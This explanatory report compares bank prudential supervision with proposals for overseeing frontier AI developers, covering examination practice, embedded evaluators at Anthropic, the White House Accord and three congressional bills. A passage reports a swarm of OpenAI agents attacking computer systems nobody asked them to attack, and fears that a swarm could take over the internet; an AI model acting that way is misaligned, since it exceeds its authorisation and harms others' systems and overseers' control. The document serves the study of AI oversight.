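# Prudential supervision of banks as a model for overseeing frontier AI developers

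## What bank supervision is and how it differs from rule-making

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by officials who can demand private information and use their judgement in deciding what to require. It is mainly prudential, which means it is concerned with whether a bank's managers run it safely enough that it will not fail and harm others. Since 2025 scholars, legislators and technology executives have proposed similar oversight for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the limit of current capabilities. In late 2026 these are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek some months behind.

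Banks need supervision because depositors can withdraw their money at any time, while the mortgages and business loans it funds are repaid over years. Usually only a few depositors withdraw at once, so banks can turn savings into long-term credit. But if many depositors lose confidence in a bank and withdraw together, it has to sell assets quickly at low prices, and the losses can cause it to fail when it might otherwise have survived. A bank can fail within days, as Silicon Valley Bank did in March 2023.

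The damage from a bank's failure can spread to other banks that lent to it, that hold the same assets and see their value fall in the forced sale, or that resemble it closely enough to frighten their own depositors. When many banks weaken together, sound businesses and households lose access to credit and a recession deepens. Shareholders bear only part of these losses, so a bank left to itself will take more risk than is good for everyone else. Deposit insurance calms depositors, but it also gives them less reason to care what the bank does with their money.

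### One bank, one risk

Regulation means making rules that apply to all firms of a kind. Supervision deals with one firm at a time, and supervisors can act on conduct that no rule forbids.

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets, made up of $60 billion in business loans and $40 billion in ten-year government bonds paying 1.5 per cent. Depositors supplied $92 billion and shareholders supplied $8 billion, which is the bank's capital and absorbs losses first. Capital rules set a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with each asset weighted by its presumed risk. Business loans typically count in full and government bonds count as zero, since the government will repay them. The bank's ratio is therefore 8 to 60, or about 13 per cent, far above the basic international minimum of 4.5 per cent.

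Now suppose market interest rates rise by three percentage points. New bonds yield 4.5 per cent, so buyers will pay less for the bank's bonds, which yield 1.5 per cent. The bank's bonds lose nearly a quarter of their market value, about $9.5 billion, which is more than all its capital. But if the bank has classified the bonds as held to maturity, accounting rules let it keep them on its books at cost, and the ratio stays at 13 per cent until depositors withdraw their money and the bank has to sell.

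A supervisor can object before interest rates move, even though the bank has broken no capital rule. An examiner (an official who inspects a supervised firm and writes up the findings) would ask for the bank's own estimate of how a three-point rise in rates would affect it, question its assumptions about how long depositors will stay, and check whether the directors ever discussed that estimate. The supervisor could then tell the board to set a limit on the risk and keep to it.

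Daniel Tarullo, a law professor who oversaw bank regulation at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2009 to 2017, argues that better rules alone can't replace supervision. His paper *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* compares bank regulation with pollution control. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney, but no one can measure a bank's probability of failure, so a rule that capped it at 1 per cent would be unenforceable. Rule-makers have to use stand-ins such as capital ratios, which work only while the assumptions behind them hold.

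Bankers have reason to make those assumptions false. Under the first international capital rules, a promise to lend for up to a year needed no capital behind it, while a longer promise did. Banks responded by offering many credit lines lasting just under a year. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and reported it. Tarullo has heard of a newer version, in which banks call a credit line "uncommitted" but informally assure the customer that they will honour it. Such lines do not appear in formal reports to regulators, so someone inside the bank has to notice them. Careless lending and faulty risk models also open a gap between a bank's capital ratio and its real condition. The gap can widen fast, because a bank's raw material is money, which managers can redirect to a new line of business far more quickly than a manufacturer can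 retool a factory.

Part of an examiner's work is plain enforcement, much like a factory inspector's. How far supervision should go beyond that is disputed. Tarullo wants supervisors to protect the balance between credit and stability that the rule-makers chose, without indirectly raising the requirements. Where no rule applies, he thinks they must strike the balance themselves. The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown and the historian Sean Vanatta take a wider view. Their article *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (2025), drawn from their book *Private Finance, Public Power*, describes supervision as a continuing negotiation over who manages the risks of finance and who answers for them, with official discretion at its core. They note that a 1954 Federal Reserve handbook listed advising bankers among a supervisor's duties, while the 2016 edition focused on compliance.

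The disagreement matters more where there are few rules, as is still the case for frontier AI. By Tarullo's reasoning, a supervisor of AI developers would start in the position US bank supervisors were in during the 1960s, settling how much risk society should accept through case-by-case decisions about individual firms.

### Who supervises banks

In the United States, a bank's supervisor depends on its charter, the licence that lets it operate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. States charter and examine their own banks, sharing the work with the Federal Reserve for state banks that have joined it and with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for other insured state banks. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks, and the FDIC runs the deposit insurance fund. American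 Affairs' *The Politics of Bank Supervision* recounts that Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve under Franklin Roosevelt, wanted it to be the only federal supervisor but did not get his way. At the launch of their book, transcribed in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), Conti-Brown and Vanatta conceded that nobody would design such a system today, but they saw some use in it because agencies with different concerns find different information. But their history also shows that supervisors competed to attract strong banks and to push weak ones onto their rivals.

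The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from more than two dozen jurisdictions. It writes minimum standards for capital, liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets a bank keeps against withdrawals) and supervision. The standards have no legal force until member countries put them into their own law. The argument for common standards is that money crosses borders easily, so a poorly supervised bank in one country is a danger to others.

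In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises banks for soundness, while the Financial Conduct Authority oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. In the euro area, the European Central Bank has directly supervised the largest banks, just over a hundred of them, since 2014. It does this through teams that combine its own staff with staff from national authorities. The national authorities supervise the smaller banks under the European Central Bank's general oversight.

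### Safety and soundness

US supervisors work to a standard of "safety and soundness". The law lets them order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" but does not define the phrase. When Congress created that power in 1966, its members relied on a description by John Horne, the official in charge of supervising savings institutions. Horne described such a practice as conduct that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and that could, if continued, result in abnormal risk, loss or damage to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds. In 1978 a federal appeals court held that Congress had intentionally left the agencies to work out the phrase's meaning over time.

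There are good reasons for leaving it open. Nobody wants perfectly safe banks, because a bank that took no risk could hold only government securities and would lend to no household or business. The right level of safety is lower than that, and Congress has never specified it. A fixed list of forbidden practices would also become outdated quickly, and bankers would work around it as they worked around the one-year line. Conti-Brown and Vanatta add a political motive, which is that Congress gives supervisors the problems it cannot settle by statute, criticizes them after each crisis, and then widens their discretion.

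Randal Quarles, Tarullo's successor at the Federal Reserve, complained that this kind of confidential discretion conflicts with a democratic government's duty to be public and predictable. Vagueness also makes supervisors' performance hard to judge. As Tarullo observes, if no one has said how safe banks should be, almost any failure looks like a failure of supervision. Supervisors' successes, meanwhile, stay secret. Conti-Brown suggested in the Brookings discussion that thousands of institutions faced the same interest-rate risk as Silicon Valley Bank and may have escaped because their supervisors nudged them out of it. He added that he did not know whether this was true and that outsiders had no way to find out.

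Two of the agencies, the OCC and FDIC, have narrowed the standard through a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) and in force since 2 November 2026. An imprudent practice by a bank is now unsafe or unsound only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or is likely to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Horne's standard required only that harm be possible. Critics of the draft objected that harm may be too late to prevent once it is likely, and that the rule would not cover improbable disasters. The agencies kept "likely" but declined to list the standards of prudent operation, leaving them to examiners' judgement. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

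### From the 1860s to 2008

Several states examined banks before the Civil War. Permanent federal supervision began with the National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864, which created national banks and a Comptroller of the Currency to oversee them. Congress chiefly wanted a sound paper currency, and secured it by making each bank back its notes with government bonds. This left the new federal examiners without a clear task. According to Conti-Brown and Vanatta, early comptrollers directed them to examine the business of banking more broadly. An examiner's report from 1866 commented on the bank president's standing, the condition of the loans and the doors of the safe. If the examiner disliked what he found, the Comptroller could close the bank or try to persuade its managers to change, but had little power to take intermediate measures.

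The weaknesses of bank supervision showed early. Charles Callender, an examiner in New York, extorted money from the banks he inspected and helped unsound ones stay open. Three of those failed in 1871. The Comptroller then let the city's bankers nominate Callender's successor. A decade later another comptroller, John Jay Knox, told Congress that an examiner who visited for a day or two could not unravel a fraud that had run for months. Knox argued that directors had to watch their staff, while the examiner would watch the directors. Modern supervision still divides the work in much the same way.

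The Comptroller knew a good deal about the banks but had no money to lend them in a panic. After the panic of 1907, Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 with power both to lend to banks and to examine them. Congress also put examiners on salaries instead of paying them a fee for each examination. Banks kept failing, at about fifty a month by 1925, and most were small rural banks outside the federal system. When the Depression came, supervisors let shaky banks stay open and hoped for a recovery.

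In March 1933 Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. Officials used what examiners knew to decide which ones could reopen, and when those banks reopened about a week later, depositors brought their money back. Conti-Brown and Vanatta treat this as the turning point, because the government had in effect vouched for the banks it let reopen. The same year, Congress created federal deposit insurance and ended the rule that made shareholders of national banks liable for losses beyond their investment. From then on the public was exposed to losses from bank failures, and supervision became a way to manage that exposure.

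Congress later gave the agencies stronger tools, including the power to order banks to stop unsafe practices and to remove bank officers in 1966, and the power to impose fines in 1978. Capital rules became binding only in 1985; until then, capital ratios were guidelines that prompted a supervisor's attention. In the years before 2008, the agencies relied more heavily on banks' own controls, and Conti-Brown argues in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton (2025) that the financial crisis proved banks cannot supervise themselves. Tarullo acknowledges that supervisors had failures but says most observers put more weight on outdated rules and the banks' own poor risk management. Because weak rules and light supervision were in place at the same time, the crisis is poor evidence about either one alone. The intensity of supervision has risen and fallen since then.

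### A supervisory year

The largest US banks each have a dedicated team of examiners, while a small bank typically sees examiners once every 12 or 18 months.

1. The team plans its work by listing the bank's main risks and choosing which of them to examine closely.
2. Throughout the year it monitors the bank, reading internal reports and meeting managers.
3. Groups of examiners then examine single subjects in depth, such as commercial property lending or interest-rate risk, by testing records and questioning staff.
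4. Supervisors rate the bank, generally once a year, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 that covers its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.
5. They issue their findings to the board in confidential letters and reports, which set out what the bank must correct.
6. Examiners follow up by checking whether the repair works, and then either close the finding or escalate it, in the last resort to a public order.

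Most of what supervisors tell a bank is not legally binding. Tarullo notes that banks usually comply anyway, and that they can become much more diligent when they need the same agency's approval for a merger.

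## The proposals to supervise AI developers as banks are supervised

Bank examiners rely on legal powers at every step of the supervisory year, and Congress has given no agency comparable powers over frontier AI developers. Proposals range from a licensing system, under which officials could halt a release, to voluntary arrangements in which a company gives outside evaluators desks and logins. The proposals differ on who examines a company, what the examiners may see, what they may order, and what brings a company under supervision.

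### A licence to train

Peter Wills makes the fullest case for a public supervisor in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of his 2025 article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. He defines supervision as the combination of officials' power to obtain private information without opening a formal investigation and their power to use their own judgement about how to respond to it.

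His scheme would start with a statute forbidding developers from doing certain things, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. A bank charter works in much the same way, since a company that wants to take deposits has to accept examiners along with the licence.

Supervisors would begin with regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results. If something worried them, they could ask for more information, read internal documents about what a model can and cannot do, interview staff at any level and sit in on meetings. Wills is particularly interested in what a developer has not announced. A supervisor with this access could learn of a jump in capabilities while only the company's staff knew, and see how the company was using its own AI tools.

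At first the supervisors would give few orders. They would pass good safety practices from one developer to another, which would raise standards at the weakest developers. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. They could also stagger releases to give institutions on which public safety depends time to adapt to a new capability.

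Because supervision gives officials so much discretion, Wills would allow it only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the dangers of discretion, and where supervision could work. He argues that frontier AI meets these conditions. Detailed rules would soon be out of date, and many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so a government needs early warning more than restrictions. Supervisors can gather information now and intervene more firmly later if they have to. He accepts that firms may struggle to know what a supervisor expects, and that officials may use their discretion arbitrarily.

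The requirement that nothing else would work is hard to meet, and the case for supervision is stronger for some risks than for others. A law requiring tests before release might be enough to stop criminals from misusing a released model. But if a company could lose control of a model it runs only on its own computers, someone has to inspect the company before there is a product, because a release test or a lawsuit would come too late.

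The same worry motivates a more intensive version of the idea, dedicated continuous supervision. Supervisors receive information all year round, not only at fixed inspections, and each company has its own team that gets to know its technology, managers and habits. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Such teams are expensive, but only a handful of US companies work at the frontier of AI, and fees from those companies could cover the cost.

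The team would want to see whatever the company's own safety staff rely on. That includes the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, logs of their outputs with customers' identities removed, and versions of models trained without the usual refusals, which show what a model could do if its safeguards failed. For some questions the team would need to examine a model's internal workings or its training data. It could usually do without the training algorithms, which are very valuable to competitors and probably matter less to a supervisor. The team would first judge how well the company manages its risks, then investigate further where something looked wrong, for example by rerunning a safety test that had given a surprising result. Its powers to order changes would match those in Wills's scheme.

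In May 2026 two professors of legal studies at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School argued in an op-ed that bank supervision is the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They preferred it to an agency that approves products, as the Food and Drug Administration does, and to product-safety laws passed by Congress. A hostile blog post, *Experts Everywhere*, quotes them as saying that banks are "too dynamic for one-time approval" and that legislated rules alone cannot govern anything so complex. They suggested that industry fees could fund the agency. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but the expert staff would have some protection from day-to-day political pressure. Companies could show the agency information that they could never safely publish, as banks already do with their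 supervisors.

The blogger replied that examiners had not prevented the failures of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic, that Chinese spies and leaking officials would get hold of the companies' secrets, and that experts should advise decision-makers rather than make the decisions themselves. The bank failures are fair evidence that supervision can't prevent every failure, but we don't know how many banks would have failed without it. Wills also worries about secrecy, because a supervisor's files on several developers would attract hackers. The professors' design partly answers the complaint about unaccountable experts by letting a president dismiss the agency's leaders, but a president could also use that power to press them to go easy on a favoured company.

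### The company or the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, is mainly about which firms the law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers above a certain size, which officials might measure by annual spending on AI research and development. Many lawmakers had instead drafted rules that apply to individual models whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power.

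Overseeing the company as a whole is closer to how bank supervision works. Bank examiners judge the managers who make loans and the systems they use to track them, rather than approving each loan. Much of what makes an AI developer safe or dangerous is also company-wide, such as its computer security, how its staff use unreleased models, and whether managers act on warnings. A rule about one model covers these things poorly, if at all. A spending threshold would also exempt small firms that adapt other companies' models.

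Its weakness is that a small team might find a cheap way to build something dangerous and stay below the threshold. Wills's computing threshold has a similar problem, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computing power. Any fixed number will probably need frequent revision. Banking law offers a partial remedy. A council of US financial regulators can place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its failure could threaten financial stability. An AI statute could combine a numerical threshold with a similar power to bring individual companies under supervision.

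### Evaluators by invitation

The best-known appeal to the banking precedent came from Anthropic, a company that would itself be supervised. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind that September. AI was speeding up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what is known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

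Amodei's plan has three steps, the last two of which concern coordination between companies and between governments. The first borrows from banking and would place embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting access much like an employee's, in AI companies. They would check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and promises, and report incidents. They would also help assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

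By November, Amodei was asking for a broader statute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. It also listed first steps that Anthropic had taken towards following the framework voluntarily.

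Meanwhile, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others. It said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they assess. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

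For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Their best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A bank examiner would normally have to raise such a disagreement in a confidential letter to the bank.

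Readers could see METR's conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose such redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than undisclosed redactions, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement where the evidence was most open to interpretation.

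The redactions also show how hard it is to keep commercial secrets out of an examination. An examiner who wants to know how fast a company's research is speeding up has to look at the research itself. Bank supervision deals with this by letting examiners see nearly everything while showing the public little, and the examiners' agency can act on what they saw without publishing it. METR has no such agency behind it, so its influence comes mainly from publication, and each redaction reduces that influence.

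METR's team was also small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. The Federal Reserve's teams of 15 to 20 people each worked on a single bank all year.

Other companies have since made a looser version of the same commitment. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Under its terms, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set them out, a frontier developer should have four layers of control:

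1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any attempt to break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

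OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord for his company, so OpenAI has also promised outside evaluation, though an outside auditor could have far less than the daily access that Anthropic has given METR. The arrangement resembles the division of labour that Comptroller Knox described, except that nobody in the accord supervises the directors. The outside evaluator reports to a committee of the board, and none of the four layers includes a public official.

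The signatories accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had by then also begun discussing an industry body that would test models before release.

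### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would go further, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

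Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act is the closest to bank supervision. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have the access that Amodei offered METR, but they would be public employees, and an agency could act on what they found. The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The Act is also the least advanced of the three, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's estimate held for that long, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in about three years at its earlier pace.

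Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. This would put the burden on the company and set a clear point for the decision. But it is closer to licensing medicines than to supervising banks, and the Wharton professors' objection to one-time approval applies to it. A developer could also use a powerful model internally for months before asking to release it. How much that matters depends on what the regulator could learn about models before developers submit them for approval.

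The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could still block a dangerous model, but it could not cite such a standard as its basis. US bank supervisors have worked in a similar way for decades under the open-ended standard of safety and soundness. OpenAI was backing the bill in September, as Rubio-Licht reported. A developer might well prefer a flexible standard to a strict one, and that preference is weak evidence of whether the bill would work.

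### Access without power

Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking law and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC in September 2026 that evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed are fundamentally different from bank examiners. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the CNBC report, gives her reasoning. Government examiners at a large bank can use internal systems and question employees, much as METR's staff can at Anthropic. But bank supervisors can also order the bank to stop an activity, restrict its growth, force out its managers and, in extreme cases, close it, while embedded evaluators can only investigate and report. If the company also picks the evaluators, limits what they see and is free to ignore them, Hill thinks they look very much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without the government's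 help.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNBC that an audit must have consequences for the company. She calls it "audit washing" if an adverse finding changes nothing. She credited METR with being very open about its contract with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. But the contract showed that OpenAI had controlled the scope of the inquiry, what METR could look at and which findings it could publish. Raji wants a body independent of the companies to decide who is qualified to evaluate them, what the evaluators may examine and who must receive the results.

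Albert Ziegler, who leads AI at the security firm XBOW and has tested unreleased models from several developers, agreed that evaluators have no veto. But he thinks they can find and record a risk that the developer missed, which forces the company to make an informed decision before release. A written warning has some value because a manager who releases a model after reading one is in a worse position, in court and in the press, than a manager who was never warned.

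A better reply to Hill is that an individual bank examiner does not close a bank but reports to an agency, which decides whether to issue an order. Most findings never lead to an order, because bankers usually comply first. Embedded evaluators therefore do the examining half of the job, and only a legislature can supply the other half, the power to issue orders. Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in the same week as Hill's criticism that AI companies cannot check their own homework. Starting examinations before the law requires them would give a future agency people who know how to examine an AI developer, and some idea of what to ask for. Wills makes a similar argument for gathering information first and adding restrictions later.

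The reply is persuasive about what to build first, but it concedes Hill's main point. Bankers comply with informal requests because they know the supervisor may otherwise issue an order or block a merger. Without that threat, a developer that dislikes a finding can wait for press coverage to fade, and one that expects bad findings can decline to invite anyone in. Even the Comptroller of the 1860s could close a bank that ignored him. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic provide useful outside scrutiny, but it should not be called supervision.

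Hill, too, thinks supervisors need more than power. She argues that bank examiners can do their job because a detailed legal framework sets out what banks may not do, where examiners have discretion and what follows from a serious finding. Frontier AI has no such framework, and she doubts that supervision would work without one. Wills, by contrast, recommends supervision precisely because good rules are not yet possible. Banking history offers each of them some support. Supervisors used the phrase "unsafe or unsound" effectively even though it was vague. But Horne's description of it rested on accepted standards of prudence that bankers and examiners had built up over a century, whereas AI developers do not yet agree on how to measure whether a model is safe.

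As a stopgap, a supervisor could hold each developer to its own published safety commitments, which is part of what Amodei wants evaluators to check. The supervisor would then have something definite to enforce from the first day. But this would also reward the developers that promise least, so the supervisor would need the power to demand more of them fairly soon.

Hill considers bank supervision an imperfect model even with its full powers. Supervisors have missed major failures, critics regularly accuse them of being too close to the banks, and the cost of constant oversight falls hardest on small competitors. Her test for the AI companies is whether they would accept an independent supervisor with the power to order a shutdown, given what their own leaders say about the danger. All three bills and Wills's scheme would give the government some version of that power.

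### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who examines | What they may see | What they may order | What brings a company in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | Public supervisors | Regular reports, then internal documents, meetings and staff | Delays, changes to systems, loss of licence | Training above a computing threshold |
| Dedicated continuous supervision | A public team for each company | Whatever the company's safety staff rely on, all year round | The same as in Wills's scheme | Working at the frontier |
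| Wharton professors' op-ed | A fee-funded agency with Senate-confirmed leaders | Information too sensitive to publish | Powers on the model of bank supervision | Being one of the most advanced AI labs |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR and other outside evaluators | Roughly what an employee sees | Nothing, but they can publish, subject to redactions | The company's own promise, which Amodei wants Congress to make a duty for all |
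| White House Accord | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | The company's safety controls | Nothing; they report to a board committee | Signing the accord |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The company from within | Blocks on dangerous models, limits on capability growth | Developing frontier AI |
| MONITOR Act (not yet law) | A Commerce Department regulator | Models, through evaluations | Refusal of approval for a release | Seeking to release an advanced model |
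| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | A Commerce Department regulator | Models, through evaluations | Blocks on dangerous models | Developing frontier AI |

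## Continuous examination and examiners based inside the firm

Embedded evaluators do the examining half of a supervisor's job, and examining a large bank takes a sizeable staff all year. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes this work from inside the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, using its staffing records up to 2014. The New York Fed then had about 675 supervisory staff. In early 2016 it oversaw twelve of the sixteen firms that the Federal Reserve considered most important to financial stability.

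### A team for each bank

Each of the largest firms had its own team of 8 to 21 examiners, 12 on average. Specialists in particular kinds of risk, such as bad loans or shortages of cash, added about nine more per firm. Some of these firms employed more than 200,000 people, so the examiners could not check everything. The Federal Reserve leaves each bank to identify and manage its own risks, and the team mainly judges how well the bank does this.

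Team members each deal with different people in the bank's hierarchy. A senior supervisory officer deals with the chief executive and the board, and a deputy deals with the executives just below them. Financial analysts meet the chief financial officer, other members meet the heads of each line of business, and the risk specialists meet internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff. Examiners often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. They also ask managers to explain their choices, with questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

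The senior officer draws up the team's annual plan, which the bank does not see, and leaves some time in it for unexpected issues. For the largest firms, a committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities and revisits them twice a year.

The team spends most of the year monitoring the bank. It can ask for any report the bank produces, and it receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures on the bank's businesses, risks and controls. Examiners are particularly interested in reports written for senior managers and the board, because these show what the decision-makers knew. Examiners cannot read everything closely, so they look mainly for changes. When they find one, they can raise it at the next meeting, do a short informal review or open a formal examination.

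A targeted examination covers one subject. The team notifies the bank by letter, asks for documents, and writes a memo listing its questions and the tests it will run. For example, it might sample loans and check whether the bank followed its own lending policy. Other supervisors review the findings before the team presents them to the bank at a closing meeting and sends a formal report.

Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC from 2021 to 2025, wrote in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that an examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. He thinks this is too slow and rigid for firms that change quickly. He would keep full examinations for the bigger risks and use software for routine checks. Examiners at the New York Fed had already partly addressed the problem by often choosing informal reviews, which they could start sooner. In 2014 the equivalent of about 190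 full-time staff worked on the largest firms. Formal examinations of single firms took up 25 of them, informal reviews 21, and routine monitoring and other duties 113.

The remaining 30 worked on horizontal programmes, in which supervisors examine the same issue at several firms at once. An examiner who sees only one bank may mistake its habits for normal practice. By comparing banks, supervisors can find one with unusually weak controls, or notice that many have made the same bet. Hsu recalls that before the 2008 crisis, separate teams applied different standards, and many believed the bank they supervised was above average. The Federal Reserve's annual review of capital planning covered 33 firms in 2016. If officials objected to a firm's plan, they could restrict its dividends.

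### On site or off site

The New York Fed's teams used to work in offices inside the banks, where they spent roughly 90 per cent of their hours in the ten years before 2014. By 2014 they spent about 55 per cent of their hours there, and the New York Fed was moving them permanently into its own offices. Examiners could by then read a bank's internal systems remotely, and managers wanted the teams to talk to one another more and stay independent of the banks.

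The OCC has traditionally stationed resident examiners at the largest national banks, while British supervisors work mostly from their own offices and visit when they need to. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they walk the site, check equipment and watch the operators. An inspector has to be there to notice a leaking valve or careless work by operators. Nearly everything a bank does leaves an electronic record, so its examiners have less need to be in the building.

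It is hard to tell how much an examiner's presence adds. A June 2026 European Central Bank paper by Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*, compared three groups of large euro-area banks. Inspectors visited 22 of them in 2021 and 2022 to examine their commercial property lending, supervisors reviewed the same lending remotely at another 15, and 44 received neither. Relative to the banks that received neither, the inspected banks raised their reserves by 12 to 15 per cent of the value of their bad property loans, and the increase lasted at least two years. Reserves also rose after the remote reviews, but that effect was gone after two quarters.

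Jo and colleagues describe these results as associations, because supervisors chose the banks based on their risks. Inspections also typically ended in binding demands, while the remote reviews were lighter comparisons across banks. The lasting effect may therefore have come mostly from the demands and the follow-up rather than from having inspectors in the building.

### Evidence that examination changes behaviour

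Supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them, so simply comparing heavily examined banks with others would make examination look harmful. Economists have instead looked for cases where the amount of supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition.

The most dramatic case involved thrifts, American savings institutions that mainly lent to home buyers. In September 1983 the regional office that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. Thirty-seven of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors remained to oversee almost 500 thrifts. Oversight took about two years to return to normal.

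*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared the district's federally chartered thrifts with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same rules. By the end of 1985, the share of assets held in risky property investments had risen by over 7 percentage points more at the neglected thrifts than at the others. Their total assets had also grown 15 to 21 per cent more on average. Thrifts then had capital of only about 3.5 per cent of assets, so modest losses on the extra lending could wipe out many of them.

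The thrifts' published capital ratios did not reveal the growing risk. They rose slightly compared with those of other thrifts because managers padded them with items such as goodwill, while solid capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets. Early in 1986 other districts promised 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the build-up of risk stopped. The visiting staff had no previous knowledge of the thrifts, so even examiners new to a firm can have an effect if there are enough of them. Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the lapse caused 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

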